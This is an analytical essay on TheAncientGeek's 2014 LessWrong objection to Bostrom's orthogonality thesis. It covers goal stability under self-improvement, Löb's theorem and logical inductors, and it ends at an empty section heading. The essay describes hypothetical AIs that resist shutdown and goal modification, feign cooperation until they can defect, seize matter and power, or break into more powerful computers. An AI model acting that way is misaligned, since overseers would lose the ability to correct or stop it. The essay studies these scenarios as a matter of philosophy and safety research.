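# TheAncientGeek's objections to the orthogonality thesis

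## The thesis, the commenter and the 2014 discussion

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined "in principle" with "more or less any final goal". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and this wording, which is the usual one. On this view, a machine could be extremely intelligent and still aim at something that people find pointless or horrible. The thesis became widely known through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he uses it to support the argument that machines much more intelligent than people could be a danger to them.

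In November 2014, a reading group on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reached the chapter on the thesis. A commenter with the pseudonym TheAncientGeek raised an unusual objection. The commenter granted that a mind can, at any one moment, combine almost any goal with almost any level of intelligence. But the argument for dangerous AI requires that the machine keep its goal while it makes itself more intelligent, and TheAncientGeek thought this was a much stronger claim with much less support.

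### What the thesis claims

The reasoning behind the thesis predates the book and comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The philosopher Danaher reviewed the book in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) and found little difference between its arguments and the earlier paper's. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point stands for an agent with a particular level of intelligence and a particular final goal. According to the thesis, nearly every point is an agent that could logically exist. Bostrom says "nearly" because he allows for a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a very complicated goal.

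Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This includes working out how to bring about a result, but not judging which results are worth having. He illustrates the point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in the sense that the thesis requires.

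Anyone who thinks that real intelligence includes seeing what is worth doing will find the thesis false, or will think it is about something else. Bostrom uses the narrow definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can have great influence on the world while failing every philosophical test of good sense.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so for them money is an instrumental goal. Agents gain and lose instrumental goals as they learn things. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence 9* gave the example of someone who learns that the milk has run out and so no longer has a reason to open the fridge. The thesis is only about final goals, so it doesn't cover changes like this.

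Bostrom sets all this in the space of all minds that could exist, which LessWrong writers call "mindspace". Human minds form a small cluster in it. Bostrom writes that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet someone comparing their brains might be unable to tell which was whose. People's sense of what a mind naturally wants therefore rests on a tiny and unrepresentative sample. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, who describes old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently didn't consider why a giant insect with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

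An artificial mind could be stranger than the monster. The monster evolved, so one might expect it to care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom's examples of goals it might have instead are counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

### From the thesis to unfriendly AI

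The last of these became the stock example. A paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The goal is deliberately silly, to separate the quality of the planning from the worth of the plan. Yudkowsky makes the same separation in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry he edited with others, by imagining a visiting alien who credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would want the money rather than the paperclips, but an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan in the same way.

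None of this yet shows any danger. The entry first appeared on a reference site as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, and there it ties the thesis to two practical propositions. People could build a nice AI. They could also try and fail, and in that case the AI would not decide to be nice of its own accord. So the thesis removes a reassurance, the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that it ought to behave well. Getting from there to unfriendly AI takes more premises. (Unfriendly AI, or UFAI, is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are not compatible with human welfare.)

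One of them is what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis: some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. The paperclip maximizer, for example, will make more paperclips if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It will also make more if its future self still wants paperclips, so it has a reason to protect its goal from alteration. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy would also help it make paperclips.

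Modest goals do not obviously avoid this. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. It could use further resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and it could keep checking for as long as it had nothing better to do. The agent could have reason to harm humans without any malice, because they might interfere with it and are made of atoms it could use.

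The remaining premise is about power. A paperclip maximizer with the abilities of an average office worker would be no more than a nuisance. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises Bostrom's answer. A machine with intelligence like ours could soon design a smarter version of itself, and that version could design one smarter still, until the result exceeded human ability by as much as human ability exceeds a mouse's. This process is called self-improvement, in which an AI raises its own intelligence by changing itself or building a successor. Bostrom adds that an agent with open-ended goals has an especially strong reason to improve itself when it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because the first might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an agent could cooperate with people for as long as cooperation served its goal. Bostrom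 writes that an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would change its conduct at once if it came to expect more digits from a world without humans.

The premise about power brings time into the argument. The orthogonality thesis describes a single point on the graph, an agent with one goal and one level of intelligence. A self-improving AI moves across the graph from modest to enormous intelligence, and the argument needs it to end up with its original goal, or at least to settle on some harmful goal and keep it. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this, which is that the agent has an interest in protecting its goal. But that reason is not part of the orthogonality thesis, so someone could accept the thesis and still doubt the reason, as TheAncientGeek did.

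### The commenter and the reading group

TheAncientGeek has written only comments on LessWrong, not top-level posts, so the objection never became an essay. The most recent comments, in *All of TheAncientGeek's Comments + Replies*, cover consciousness, the interpretation of quantum mechanics, the basis of morality and "meta-rationality" (the idea that no single system of reasoning is enough for every situation), but not orthogonality. In them, TheAncientGeek habitually asks what a word covers before accepting a claim that contains it. In a long dispute over whether robots could feel pain, for example, TheAncientGeek objected to redefining pain as a mere behavioural twitch, arguing that a twitch that does not hurt has no ethical interest.

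A separate account with the display name The Ancient Geek has commented on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, about related topics such as the difference between controlling an AI and aligning it. Its profile lists no connection with the other account, so its comments are poor evidence of what TheAncientGeek thought in 2014.

Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to study the safety of advanced AI, ran the reading group. Each week she posted a summary of a few pages of *Superintelligence* with notes and questions, and anyone could reply. The ninth session, in the week of 10 November 2014, covered only the opening pages of chapter 7.

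Most of Grace's post was an excerpt from Danaher's review, which concerns a different objection to the thesis. The objection is that some true beliefs may be motivating in themselves, so that anyone who holds them must want to act on them. If moral truths are of this kind, and if a more intelligent agent discovers more truths, then a superintelligence could not have just any goal. Danaher had some sympathy with a version of this objection but thought it uncertain, and given the stakes he recommended proceeding for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true. Part of the thread went over Bostrom's several replies to the objection.

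Elsewhere in *Superintelligence 9*, one participant found the thesis so obvious, technicalities aside, that they worried they had misunderstood the other side. Another doubted that humans, the only general intelligences then available for study, have final goals rather than a bundle of strong tendencies left by evolution. Someone else suspected that the range of possible goals grows with intelligence, since people have goals that a cow cannot conceive of. In her own list of research questions, Grace came close to TheAncientGeek's concern. She asked which kinds of general intelligence are plausible, granted that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible in principle.

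TheAncientGeek's argument grew out of a side conversation. A reader who found orthogonality one of the least convincing parts of the book asked how widely people accepted it. The replies turned to whether an agent with a well-defined goal would ever have reason to change it, and then to paperclip maximizers ("paperclippers"). One participant said that a paperclipper is dangerous only if it is fairly stable, and another asked why. After a brief exchange about which claim was in question, the first participant replied "I've added a longer treatment" and linked to a new comment of several hundred words elsewhere in the thread.

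That link is good evidence that one person wrote both the remark and the long comment. That person was probably TheAncientGeek, but the evidence for this is weaker. Neither text contains its writer's name. The hurried typing and the habit of sorting a claim into its versions match TheAncientGeek's signed comments, but plenty of people on the forum type fast and draw distinctions.

The long comment begins by noting that several claims are called the orthogonality thesis. Some are trivially false, some are trivially true, and only some are useful in an argument for UFAI. The obviously true version is about a momentary combination, a goal and a level of intelligence found together in one agent at one time. The UFAI argument depends on a stable combination, in which the agent keeps its goal while its intelligence changes. That requires both goal stability and a capacity for self-improvement.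 The commenter thought neither could be assumed, because humans appear to lack the first and AI research up to 2014 had largely failed to achieve the second. The two may also conflict, because an AI that wants to be sure a modification will preserve its goals has to predict a successor more intelligent than itself. On this point the commenter quoted another LessWrong writer, Squark, on an obstacle in mathematical logic to proving that goals will be preserved. The commenter then considered what would follow if goals did drift. An AI that wanted paperclips only for a while would be little threat, the commenter argued, and paperclips make a poor attractor, a state that a changing system tends to move towards and stay in. Goals that promote survival and reproduction are better candidates. Drifting goals would also rule out MIRI's favoured route to safety, which was to work out friendly goals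 and fix them in the machine permanently. The commenter conceded in brackets, late in the comment, that this was not a claim that unstable goals are particularly likely, and could not say what proportion of AIs would avoid the risk by declining to modify themselves.

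## Possible, likely and stable combinations

TheAncientGeek notes in a long comment that some versions of the thesis are trivially false. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's Oxford colleague, concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, that it is false if taken literally. One of his examples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. (A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given consistent system of proof cannot prove.) If the agent became that being, it could not prove the statement. Armstrong excludes such goals from the start, along with any goal so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what the goal was.

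The remaining question is how much the true versions of the thesis can support. The comment contrasts momentary combinations of a goal and a level of intelligence with stable ones, and mentions likelihood only in passing. One might therefore claim three different things about a combination: that it can exist, that it is likely to arise, and that it lasts while the agent improves itself.

### One goal, three claims

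To make a great many paperclips, a machine has to answer two questions, according to Arbital's entry: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a high number. These are ordinary factual questions. A machine that answered them extremely well and acted on the answers would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. If one such design is possible, the first claim is true, however many other AIs are well behaved.

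How likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer depends on who builds AI, what methods they use, and what mistakes they make. Hardly anyone wants a universe full of paperclips, so it would presumably happen by accident. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand or making paperclips, than one with human-like values. This is a conjecture about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it. He warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, human-friendly or otherwise.

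The fact that a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence could exist doesn't show that it would keep its goal after rewriting its own planning software many times. It might stop pursuing paperclips, or come to mean something different by "paperclip". Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Arbital's entry, asks whether such a machine might interpret the word more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

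A combination of intelligence and goal can be likely without being stable, and vice versa. People might never build a paperclip maximizer, even though it would keep its goal forever if they did. Or careless companies might build them often, and each might change to another goal within a week.

The third claim also has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that some possible AI keeps its paperclip goal all the way up to superintelligence. This is another existence claim, and it is much easier to believe than the strong version, which is that the self-improving AIs people actually build will generally keep their goals. TheAncientGeek somewhat conflates the two, asking in the comment for an orthogonality thesis about lasting combinations and then arguing partly from how rare goal stability and self-improvement may be in mindspace. But rarity in mindspace is weak evidence about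 what people will build, because engineers do not pick minds at random. They look for designs with the properties they want, and they may well want both goal stability and self-improvement.

### What "in principle" covers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks the main ambiguity in the thesis is the phrase "could in principle". It may mean only that an agent exists, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing of intelligence level and goal, while some pairings are much more natural and statistically likely than others. Bostrom's 2012 text supports this reading, since the points on his graph represent only logically possible agents, subject to some weak constraints.

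Two of the constraints apply at a single moment. Very simple systems are limited in what they can want, and an agent that really has a goal, as opposed to a stored description of one, may need to connect the goal with its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. The remaining constraint applies over time. Bostrom writes that minds able to modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints". His example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which could exist but might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent with such a goal would have become intelligent in the first place.

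Bostrom treats the mind that wants to be stupid, and loses its intelligence as a result, as an oddity that should not obscure the main idea. TheAncientGeek in effect suspects that such unstable combinations of goal and intelligence are common. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might lose its goal as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom's paper allows for this. He says people could predict a superintelligence's behaviour from its designers' intentions if the designers can engineer a goal system that "stably pursues" what they chose. He also warns that copying a human brain to make an AI, or enhancing the copy afterwards, could easily corrupt the original person's values. He did not offer the orthogonality thesis as a reason to think that goals would last.

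Yudkowsky divides the thesis differently, into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips, since making them is a solvable problem. The strong form is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. It could go on wanting paperclips without a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and so made it less intelligent.

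Both forms concern whether at least one suitable agent exists. Arbital's entry says that the thesis need not hold for every design, and gives AIXI-tl as an exception. This theoretical agent can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about creating diamonds in the world.

The strong form is still open to dispute. In the comments there, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high if the thesis requires an agent with an arbitrary goal to be as efficient as any other agent. He thought some useful algorithms might naturally optimise for sense data, for example, so an agent with a goal in the outside world would permanently use part of its resources to redirect those algorithms.

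He did not think a small handicap would matter much. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive than its rival still wins about 48% of the time. Its odds would be worse with a larger handicap, or over a longer period in which luck averages out. The agent would then be possible but unlikely to end up in charge, and the weak form of the thesis would still be true.

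### Motivating beliefs

Danaher objects that some true beliefs may be motivating in themselves. This objection is persuasive mainly if one accepts moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that can be discovered.

The quickest answer comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not want the thesis to depend on a disputed theory, so he gives three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Or an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent, in the sense of being good at planning, without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or it might be possible to build an intelligent system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

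In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Danaher finds these replies intriguing. He thinks a committed moral realist will reject the first and say that moral beliefs are exactly the ones that would overwhelm everything else. He finds the second harder to defeat. People would presumably try to build AIs that form true beliefs, but Bostrom only needs to show that skill at planning does not *entail* true beliefs about morality. Danaher has trouble imagining the alien system. One participant in *Superintelligence 9* thought Bostrom was splitting hairs. The participant argued that a motive is strong only in comparison with other motives, so saying that desires could always override the motivating beliefs amounts to saying that Hume was close enough to right.

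TheAncientGeek's objection doesn't depend on this debate. If Hume was right and there are no moral facts, Danaher's objection fails, but a self-improving AI might still fail to pass its goal on to its next version. This could happen even if the AI learned nothing that changed its mind. Bostrom's three replies don't help much against this objection either. An AI with an overriding desire for paperclips has a powerful motive to preserve that desire but may lack the skill to do so.

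Danaher noticed something close to this. He reads Bostrom as supposing that people *could* program an AI with "dynamically stable and overwhelming" final goals, and points out that Bostrom relies on this possibility when answering critics. Danaher did not explore whether the possibility is realistic.

TheAncientGeek's objection thus needs fewer premises than Danaher's, but it is less reassuring. If Danaher's objection succeeded, a superintelligence would end up moral, whatever that turned out to involve, whereas goals that change by mistake could become anything.

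### A successor with the same goal

Armstrong comes closer to claiming that goals last than Bostrom does in his definition. He says at the outset that he will not try to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", which he thinks could be hard even to define. He argues in three steps that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would maximise any reward signal but that no real computer could run. He imagines asking an agent of this kind to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would serve the same goal.

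He then considers AIs of human ability. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks that people who could build an AI could give it any goal that some human has had. To go beyond human goals, they could take an AI modelled on a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replace saving lives with making paperclips. He admits that this is more speculative. He also suggests joining an AI that cares about its own survival to a simple program that punishes it unless it makes progress towards the chosen goal.

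The last step concerns superhuman AI, where Armstrong says the thesis "seems the most vulnerable". A superintelligence would come out of some process, such as directed evolution or self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. Armstrong mainly argues against the belief that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, whatever their makers wanted. If that were true, an agent with some other goal, clever enough to build a superintelligence, would always fail to build one that shared its goal. It would fail even if it foresaw the problem and did everything it could to avoid it, or if it raised its own intelligence step by step. Armstrong finds this very unlikely.

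This is nearly the claim that TheAncientGeek asks for. But it depends heavily on the builders' motive. They would try hard to keep the goal, so it would be strange if they always failed. TheAncientGeek replies that wanting to preserve goals does not imply being able to. The paperclip scenario would also be in doubt even if the builders only usually failed.

Armstrong was arguing against convergence, not random drift. He asks why AIs that miss their intended goals should end up with one of a small set of goals, when accidents and bad programming might produce a wider range than anyone intended. Goal drift would be consistent with his conclusion, because an AI's intelligence would still reveal very little about what it wanted. He says his arguments do not prove the thesis for AIs that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

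Yudkowsky's version of the thesis claims more than Bostrom's. According to Arbital's entry, which refers to research as late as 2017, it would count against orthogonality if agents with goals other than kindness to all sapient life had special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing those goals or what kind of successor would share them. TheAncientGeek wrote in 2014 that the standard thesis does not deal with how agents develop. That is fair to Bostrom's definition, apart from the caveat about minds that want to be stupid, but it does not fit Yudkowsky's later version.

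The entry describes a difficulty that does not affect kind goals, while TheAncientGeek describes one that affects all goals equally. An AI with the second difficulty would find it as hard to preserve a goal of being kind as a goal of making paperclips. It is unclear from the entry's wording whether such a general difficulty would contradict the strong form of the thesis.

### Later critics

Others have since made much the same distinction. In January 2016, Geraschenko worried that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of orthogonality but apply a "useful-but-implausible" one, and that they may not notice the switch. One of his test cases was an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the size of mindspace shows that paperclip maximizers exist, it should also show that powerful agents with these circular preferences exist, yet the defenders he had talked to ruled those out.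 He compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many numbers.

Yudkowsky replied that the argument from size was only a first challenge to the habit of asking what "AI" wants, as if it were a single new species. He thought the later arguments were stronger, especially the argument that an agent has reason to refuse changes to its goals. In his view, that argument does not support circular preferences. Geraschenko accepted that AIs would try to preserve their preferences, but answered in the exchange beneath Arbital's entry that this does not show they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. TheAncientGeek had made almost the same point fourteen months earlier.

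A few months later, Gillis (2016) made all three claims in one sentence of *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, saying that a state can exist within a space without being stable, and without taking up more than an infinitesimal share of the probability. Gillis expects drift for a different reason than TheAncientGeek does. An AI that makes fundamental discoveries will have to replace its picture of the world and then work out what its old goal means in the new one. Gillis suggests that humans survive such upheavals because their values are loose and divided. If that is the only way to survive them, any AI capable of pioneering science will be open to changes in its values, and a rigid paperclip maximizer will not get far enough to be dangerous. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and the evidence for it is mostly an analogy with human psychology. Gillis concedes that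 this conclusion may not be very reassuring, since the AI could drift to some other alien goal and then consume the universe.

In 2022, a critic in the effective altruism movement focused on the gap between possible and likely, and partly blamed the thesis's name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, an AI's intelligence would give no information about its goals, which is far more than Bostrom or Armstrong tried to prove. A 2026 LessWrong post, *No strong orthogonality from selection pressure*, also separates logical possibility from empirical reality before making its own case. Neither writer mentions TheAncientGeek, and there is no evidence that either had read the comment.

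### A warning or a forecast

None of this refutes the thesis, and TheAncientGeek, who called the momentary version obviously true, did not say that it did. Defenders usually reply that the thesis was only meant to show that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and their own texts support this. Armstrong tells AI designers that the thesis's relevance to them is "mainly limited to a warning". Bostrom concludes that people cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the case for AI risk he denied. The first step was the thesis, which Yudkowsky explained partly as the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan (2016) agreed with that part at once and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

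Even weak support for the orthogonality thesis may be enough to justify a warning. A participant in *Superintelligence 9* remarked that a 50% chance that the thesis is correct should make people act much as they would if someone had proved it. That seems right for deciding whether to take care over an AI's goals, but it doesn't help estimate how probable a disaster is or what kind to expect. Bostrom argues separately that an agent will protect its goal, so TheAncientGeek's objection is most damaging to people who rely on the orthogonality thesis alone.

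However, the momentary version is not quite enough even for the warning, because people who hope that a clever machine will turn out kind are often hoping that its goals will change. One of the views that Arbital's entry sets against orthogonality is that an AI designed to make paperclips would reflect on the goal, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. Someone who believes this can accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might exist briefly. Answering them requires only the fairly weak claim that an AI's goals do not reliably move towards kindness as it becomes more intelligent. The goals might stay the same or change in any direction. TheAncientGeek never claimed that unstable goals would lead to friendliness, so the warning would survive even if the rest of the objection were correct.

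## Whether a self-improving AI can keep its goals

TheAncientGeek accepts that an AI would plausibly want to keep its goals, but doubts that it could. The argument in *Superintelligence 9* is only a few sentences long, and some of its claims are much better supported than others.

### The argument, premise by premise

A student may sincerely want to care about a political cause as much at sixty as at twenty, but have no way of making sure they will. So it is hard to deny that an agent can want to keep a goal without being able to. This matters because the usual reason for expecting a self-improving AI's goals to stay stable is that it would want to keep them.

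TheAncientGeek points to humans and adds that nobody knows how to engineer goal stability. The human case is weak evidence, though. Bostrom agrees that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, but suggests that this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. People also sometimes change a goal knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Some human drift therefore happens to people who aren't trying to prevent it, which tells us little about an agent that tries hard to keep its goals. A participant in the reading group also pointed out that evolution is very bad at producing consistency in complex systems, and thought people would most likely build an artificial agent to know what it wants. That was a reasonable guess about a hand-written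 program, but it fits modern language models less well, because developers shape them with examples and rewards instead of writing a goal into the code.

TheAncientGeek infers from these premises that "no goal stable system of any complexity exists on this planet". This doesn't follow, because the premises concern humans and what engineers know, and a system could have stable goals even if nobody knew how to build them in. TheAncientGeek also concludes, in the same sentence, that nobody can assume goal stability as a default. This weaker conclusion does follow, and it is enough to put the burden of proof on people who predict a lasting paperclip maximizer.

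The last premise is that an AI would find it difficult to predict a more complex successor. Predicting the successor's every move must be difficult, since an AI that could do so would already be about as clever as the successor. But an AI might be able to predict its successor's goals without predicting its moves. A shopkeeper who couldn't fill in his own tax return can still be fairly sure that the accountant he hires is working for him. The premise therefore depends on whether a weaker mind can reach this kind of general conclusion about a stronger one. TheAncientGeek thought mathematical logic gave a reason to say it can't.

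### Löb's theorem and Lucy

The reason comes from Squark's *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* (2014), which starts with a puzzle about trusting proofs. Take Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose someone has no proof of a sentence s but does have a proof that a proof of s exists. Common sense treats this as good enough. For PA to support the same reasoning, it would have to prove, for every s, that if s has a proof then s is true. Write Prov(s) for "PA has a proof of s" and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is then:

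If PA ⊢ Prov(s) → s, then PA ⊢ s.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if s has a proof in PA, then s" only when it can also prove s. This is odd, because anyone who trusts PA believes the statement for every s.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a proof, then s", and suppose that PA proves Prov(s) → s. If L has a proof, PA can also prove Prov(L), and from L and Prov(L) it can prove s. So Prov(L) implies Prov(s), which by our supposition implies s. PA has therefore proved that if L has a proof, then s. This is equivalent to L, so PA can prove L. It can then prove Prov(L), and s follows.

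For example, let s be "0 = 1". If PA could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, that is, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the missing step to PA as a new rule doesn't help, because the enlarged system can go from "PA has a proof of s" to s but cannot do the same for its own proofs. Squark tries adding an infinite series of such rules and runs into the same difficulty.

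Squark then imagines an AI called Lucy, who looks for proofs that an action will increase expected utility (roughly, how well she can expect things to turn out, judged by her goal) and acts on them. One possible action is to turn herself into a successor, Lucy2, who reasons in the same formal system. Lucy would like to argue that Lucy2 will take an action only after proving that it increases expected utility, that whatever Lucy2 has proved is true, and that Lucy2's actions will therefore be good. The middle step is Prov(s) → s. Lucy can prove it only for actions she can already prove good herself, so she would have to check Lucy2's actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of having a cleverer successor. She could more easily approve a successor with a weaker formal system, but in a line of such successors, each would have a weaker system than the one before.

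The obstacle also arises without self-modification. If Lucy learns that another agent, Kurt, has proved a theorem in the same system, but doesn't know his proof, she cannot conclude that the theorem is true.

TheAncientGeek describes the result as a proof that less powerful formal systems cannot predict the abilities of more powerful ones. That isn't quite right, because the difficulty already arises with Lucy and Lucy2, which use the *same* system. The strength of a formal system also isn't a measure of intelligence, since Lucy2 could have Lucy's axioms and find proofs a million times faster. And the theorem is about Lucy's inability to prove that Lucy2's reasoning is sound, not about goals, since Lucy2 judges actions by the same expected utility as Lucy.

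So Löb's theorem limits one kind of proof, but does not show that goals will drift. If Lucy insists on proof, she will refuse to become Lucy2, and will keep both her goal and her present level of intelligence. (Someone else in the reading group expected this sort of trade-off between self-improvement and goal stability.) Lucy's goal would change only if she modified herself without a proof and made a mistake.

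A commenter on Squark's post asked why Lucy couldn't just assume that she is sane, as humans do. Squark replied that formal logic doesn't allow this. Programmers could let her approve self-modifications on weaker grounds than proof, but they would have to define self-modification in advance, and Lucy might instead break into a more powerful computer and program it to be Lucy2. The commenter also objected that, by the same argument, Lucy would have trouble trusting her own future self even if she never changed. Squark agreed that she couldn't justify dodging a falling anvil by reasoning that she would do good things if she survived, but thought she could still act on the first step of a plan that she had proved good as a whole. This answer may preserve Lucy's ability to plan, but people make plans without proving that their own reasoning is sound, which suggests that the obstacle mainly affects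 agents that accept nothing less than proof.

An AI that accepted less than a guarantee could still be reliable, though small risks would add up over many modifications. If each modification had an independent 1% chance of altering the goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. If the chance were 0.01% each time, that would rise to about 99%. The goal's survival therefore depends heavily on how small the risk is and on whether the AI gets better at checking its work as it improves. TheAncientGeek doesn't estimate either, and Löb's theorem doesn't help to do so.

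### Evidence in place of proof

Squark's remedy is to let Lucy weigh evidence. It extends another LessWrong writer's method for handling axioms that contradict each other, which allow proofs both of s and of not-s. The method gives short proofs more weight than long ones, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. Suppose there is one proof of s, 10 bits long, and one proof of not-s, 12 bits long. (Real proofs are much longer.) The first has four times the weight of the second, so s gets a probability of 4/5. Squark reaches the same figure by choosing the probability q that makes a total penalty as small as possible:

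2⁻¹⁰(1 − q)² + 2⁻¹²q²

In general the result is a range of probabilities and not a single number.

The new element is evidence about evidence. For example, a proof that s is at least 90% probable also counts in favour of s, with nine-tenths the strength of a direct proof, but it cannot raise the probability of s above 90%. This is meant to let Lucy become more confident of a statement after learning that Lucy2 or Kurt has proved it, without the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

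One commenter doubted that strong evidence of strong evidence is always strong evidence. Squark answered that the strengths multiply, so a long chain of indirect evidence counts for less. The method is also very slow, and even an approximation that ignores evidence above a certain length takes time that grows exponentially with that length.

TheAncientGeek mentions this remedy in one sentence, doesn't say why it would fail, and then discusses what would follow if goals were unstable. This omission weakens the premise, because its formal support comes from an author who described the obstacle to suggest a way around it.

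Researchers at MIRI got further in 2016 with logical inductors. A logical inductor has access to a slow process that proves one theorem after another, and it learns to assign sensible probabilities to sentences well before the process proves or disproves them. It also learns to trust its own future beliefs while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference, which is much of what Lucy lacked. However, the theorems about logical inductors describe what happens in the long run, not how well a practical machine would do by a given date. They also cover only beliefs, so an AI that trusted its successor's beliefs would still need a reason to think the successor would use them for the same purpose.

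### Reasons to expect stable goals

However, the agent also has an interest in protecting its goal, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. He considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

He lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

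- It might want to make an impression on others who can inspect its goals. For example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change.
- Others might have preferences about what its goals are, and it might want to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
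- Part of its goal might cost more to store or process than it is worth, if the situations in which that part matters hardly ever arise.

In all four cases the agent chooses the change. Bostrom's list doesn't include an agent that tries to keep its goal and fails, which is the case TheAncientGeek has in mind. But motive still matters, as it does in Armstrong's argument about successors. An agent that cares about its goal will check modifications carefully and can reject the doubtful ones. It may also get better at this as it becomes more intelligent. If so, the early modifications are the most dangerous, because the AI makes them when it is least able to foresee their effects.

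Other participants in *Superintelligence 9* argued about much the same thing in a separate part of the thread, without referring to TheAncientGeek's long comment. One claimed that people could predict the goals of a superintelligence they had built themselves, provided that it modified itself in a goal-stable way, which this participant called "likely". Another saw no basis for "likely". The first replied that it would be "farcical" for an AI at least as smart as a human to improve itself in a way that changed its goals, because someone who wants X will look for a different improvement if the one they are considering would stop them wanting X.

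The sceptic answered that the AI's goals could change as an unintended side effect, if only because a more intelligent mind has more goals to consider. The sceptic imagined a person with a severe intellectual disability who wants only a few simple pleasures, apart from a faint wish to be more capable, and who becomes a genius by magic. The sceptic asked whether the genius would still want only those pleasures. The first participant said that the person had had the other goals all along but had been unable to begin pursuing them.

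This reply preserves the claim that the final goals stayed the same, but if a mind can have goals that it isn't yet intelligent enough to act on, its makers can't learn what it wants by watching it. The first participant admitted that simply examining its code might not be enough either. They then restricted the claim to AIs that are smart enough to improve themselves without changing their goals and do not want to change them. For a badly designed AI, they added, this "might be a superhuman feat". The restriction leaves little to disagree about, since an AI that can keep its goals and wants to will presumably keep them.

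Some apparent changes of goal are only changes of method. A third participant suggested that an AI told to save the seals might start exterminating orcas. This would alarm the people who gave the instruction, but the AI would still be trying to save seals.

### Evidence from 2026

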